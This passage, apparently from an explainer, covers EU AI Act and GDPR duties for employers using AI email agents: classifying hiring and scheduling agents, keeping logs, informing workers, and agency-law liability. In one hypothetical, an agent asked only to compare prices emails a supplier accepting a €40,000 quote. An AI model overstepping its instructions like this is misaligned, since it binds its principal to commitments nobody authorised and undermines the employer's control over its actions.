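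Article 26 also gives the employer reporting duties after it stops the agent. If the employer has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may present a risk, it must inform the vendor or distributor and the regulator without undue delay. For a serious incident, it must inform the vendor immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the regulator.

### Two agents: job applications and meetings

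Suppose an employer uses an agent to read the applications sent to its recruitment address. The agent scores each applicant, files the message under "Interview" or "Reject", and drafts the replies. Annex III includes AI intended to analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so this agent is likely to be high-risk.

The Act has an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they don't materially influence a decision. An agent that only files applications by job reference number might qualify, since that is a narrow procedural task. The scoring agent almost certainly wouldn't, because the exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, and scoring applicants on their likely performance is profiling.

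Having a recruiter press "Send" doesn't change this. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) reports that, under the European Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines, a hiring tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even when a person makes the final choice. For example, if a recruiter opens only the "Interview" folder, the agent's sorting determines which applicants are considered.

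The second agent reads requests for meetings, compares calendars and emails a suggested time. Arranging ordinary meetings isn't an Annex III use, so the employer doesn't need the exception. Annex III classifies systems by what they are for, so a scheduling agent with access to every mailbox in the company could do great damage and still not be high-risk.

Its classification could change if it started choosing which applicants got interviews, or assigning shifts based on workers' past behaviour. Even booking interviews might change it if the scheduling agent automatically acts on the choices of an agent that sorts applicants. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines cover agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

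A more likely accident is that someone tells a general email agent to rank the applications in a shared inbox. Under Article 25, an organisation that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the vendor's duties as well as its own. The original vendor normally has to help with documents and technical access. But the amended text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), removes that obligation if the vendor clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one. An employer can reduce the risk by keeping general agents out of the recruitment mailbox.

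The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) were open for consultation until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report (2026). The draft states that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Even so, Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, expect them to influence how regulators classify systems.

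### Keeping other people's messages for six months

The hiring agent's trace may include CVs, references and remarks about an applicant's health. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets an organisation keep only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and only for as long as that purpose requires. The AI Act doesn't override this. Its six-month minimum applies unless other law provides otherwise, and the 2026 amendment restates that the Act doesn't affect the GDPR or the EU's rules on confidential communications.

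An applicant might ask the employer to delete everything after three months. The AI Act allows exceptions to its logging duty under data protection law, but the GDPR's right to erasure doesn't cover data that an organisation has a legal duty to keep. The safest course is probably to keep the required log for six months with as little personal data in it as possible. It could contain a message identifier, the score, the criteria and the recruiter's decision, but not a second copy of the CV. The employer could then delete the CV on its own schedule, after allowing time for the applicant to challenge the decision.

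The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs doesn't apply to the scheduling agent, so the employer can't cite the Act as a reason to keep them that long. It needs its own reason, such as investigating security incidents, and a retention period that fits it. In the Drift theft, 19 days passed between the known mailbox access and Google's confirmation, so keeping logs for a week would not have been enough. Keeping the full text of meeting requests for five years would be hard to justify.

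Employees also need to know about the logging. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a worker whose employer had monitored his messages, partly because the national courts hadn't established whether he had been warned beforehand. For high-risk systems at work, Article 26 requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system. It also requires employers to tell applicants that such a system helps make decisions about them. A supplier who writes to Maria won't see her employer's staff policy, so the employer has to inform suppliers another way, such as in its public privacy notice.

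An investigation can interrupt the normal deletion schedule. The amendment lets the AI Office, the EU body that supervises some AI systems, order a company to keep the data the Office needs to check compliance.

### Guidance that goes further

Researchers, AI companies and government institutes from 13 countries contributed to a set of research priorities and agent-safety principles that followed a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. The ten principles for agents include auditability, traceable identity, least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs) and interruptibility. They cover autonomous agents in general, so they would apply to the scheduling agent as well as the hiring agent. They also extend responsibility to cloud platforms and open-source projects, which matters for email because the company with the most independent log often has no logging duty under the AI Act.

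The US standards institute NIST published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents in February 2026. The paper proposes a demonstration project rather than rules. In it, NIST asks how to make an agent's log tamper-proof and how to connect each action to the person who authorised it. Article 12 requires neither. NIST's questions are closer to the problem in Graeber's test, where an investigator had to combine several logs to work out which agent had used Matt's access.

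Surapani and colleagues add that a person should be able to contest an agent's actions afterwards. For a rejected applicant, someone at the company must have the authority to reopen the application, in addition to being able to find the log entry.

### Why revocation doesn't cancel an email

At 10:00 Maria's agent emails a supplier to accept a quote for €40,000, although Maria had asked it only to compare prices. An administrator cuts off the agent's access at 10:15, but the supplier still has the email, and the acceptance may have formed a contract.

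Under agency law, a representative can bind the business they act for in two main ways. Actual authority is permission the business gave. Apparent authority exists when something the business said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe the representative has permission. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, ending actual authority doesn't by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the outsider can no longer reasonably believe the representative has permission. Similarly, under Germany's Civil Code, if a business told an outsider directly about a representative's authority, that authority continues towards the outsider until the business notifies them that it has ended. This doesn't apply if the outsider knew or should have known that it had ended.

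The *Restatement* treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so an AI agent isn't a legal agent in this sense. A court might instead treat the email as the company's own statement, which is no easier for the company to disown. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The case concerned misleading information about fares rather than apparent authority, but it suggests that blaming the AI for an email would be a weak defence.

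The supplier's case is stronger if Maria's employer has paid for earlier orders that the agent placed. It is weaker if the order is a hundred times the usual size, or if every email from the agent carries a notice that only Maria can approve purchases. The outcome is less certain if someone placed the order with a stolen credential, because the employer never gave the thief any authority but may have led the supplier to trust messages from that address.

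Timing matters too. The table assumes that the supplier otherwise had good reason to trust the agent.

| What happens | Likely position |
|---|---|
| The agent accepts the supplier's offer at 10:00, and the company sends a notice at 10:20 | The notice probably comes too late, because the acceptance may already have formed a contract |
| The agent makes an offer at 10:00, and the notice arrives before the supplier accepts | In common-law countries such as England, the company can usually withdraw the offer |
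| A scheduled order goes out on Friday, after the company revoked the agent's access on Thursday, and the supplier has had no notice | The supplier may be entitled to rely on the order |
| The same order goes out, but the supplier received a notice on Thursday | The supplier can't reasonably rely on it |

### A proposed "legal kill switch"

Blycha and colleagues argue that today's technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly gave it legal authority. They propose a register that links each agent to an identified person or company, with machine-readable legal documents that software evaluates when the agent acts. Their design includes a "legal kill switch" intended to end the agent's authority.

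If the supplier's software checked such a register before accepting an order, the supplier could hardly claim to believe the agent still had authority after the register showed it had ended. But this would help only with suppliers who used the register. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework and remaining common-law liability among its limits, and they leave its legislative basis and testing as open questions. Maria's employer can't avoid a contract today by pointing to a register that the supplier never agreed to check.

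### The notice and records an organisation needs

Until something like that exists, the company has to notify people itself.

1. **Find the recipients.** Use the email service's log, and add anyone due to receive a scheduled message.
2. **Start with commitments.** Contact people who received orders, offers, price changes or new bank details before those who received meeting requests.
3. **Send a specific notice.** Identify the agent's address, the emails in question and the time its authority ended, and name a person who can confirm what still stands. Send it from another account, and telephone about anything involving payment. A statement on the company's website is weak evidence that a particular supplier knew.
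4. **Ask for a reply.** Unlike a delivery record, a reply shows that someone read the notice.

The company should keep the disputed email, the notice, any reply, and the times of the revocation and the supplier's response. It also needs a record of what it told the supplier about the agent, since apparent authority depends on that. Maria's original instructions show what the agent had permission to do, but they may not help against a supplier who never saw them.

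Six months of logs may be far too little for such a dispute, because in England a party to an ordinary contract generally has six years to sue. The GDPR allows an organisation to keep personal data it needs for legal claims, so the company can keep the records about this supplier and delete the rest of the agent's log on schedule.
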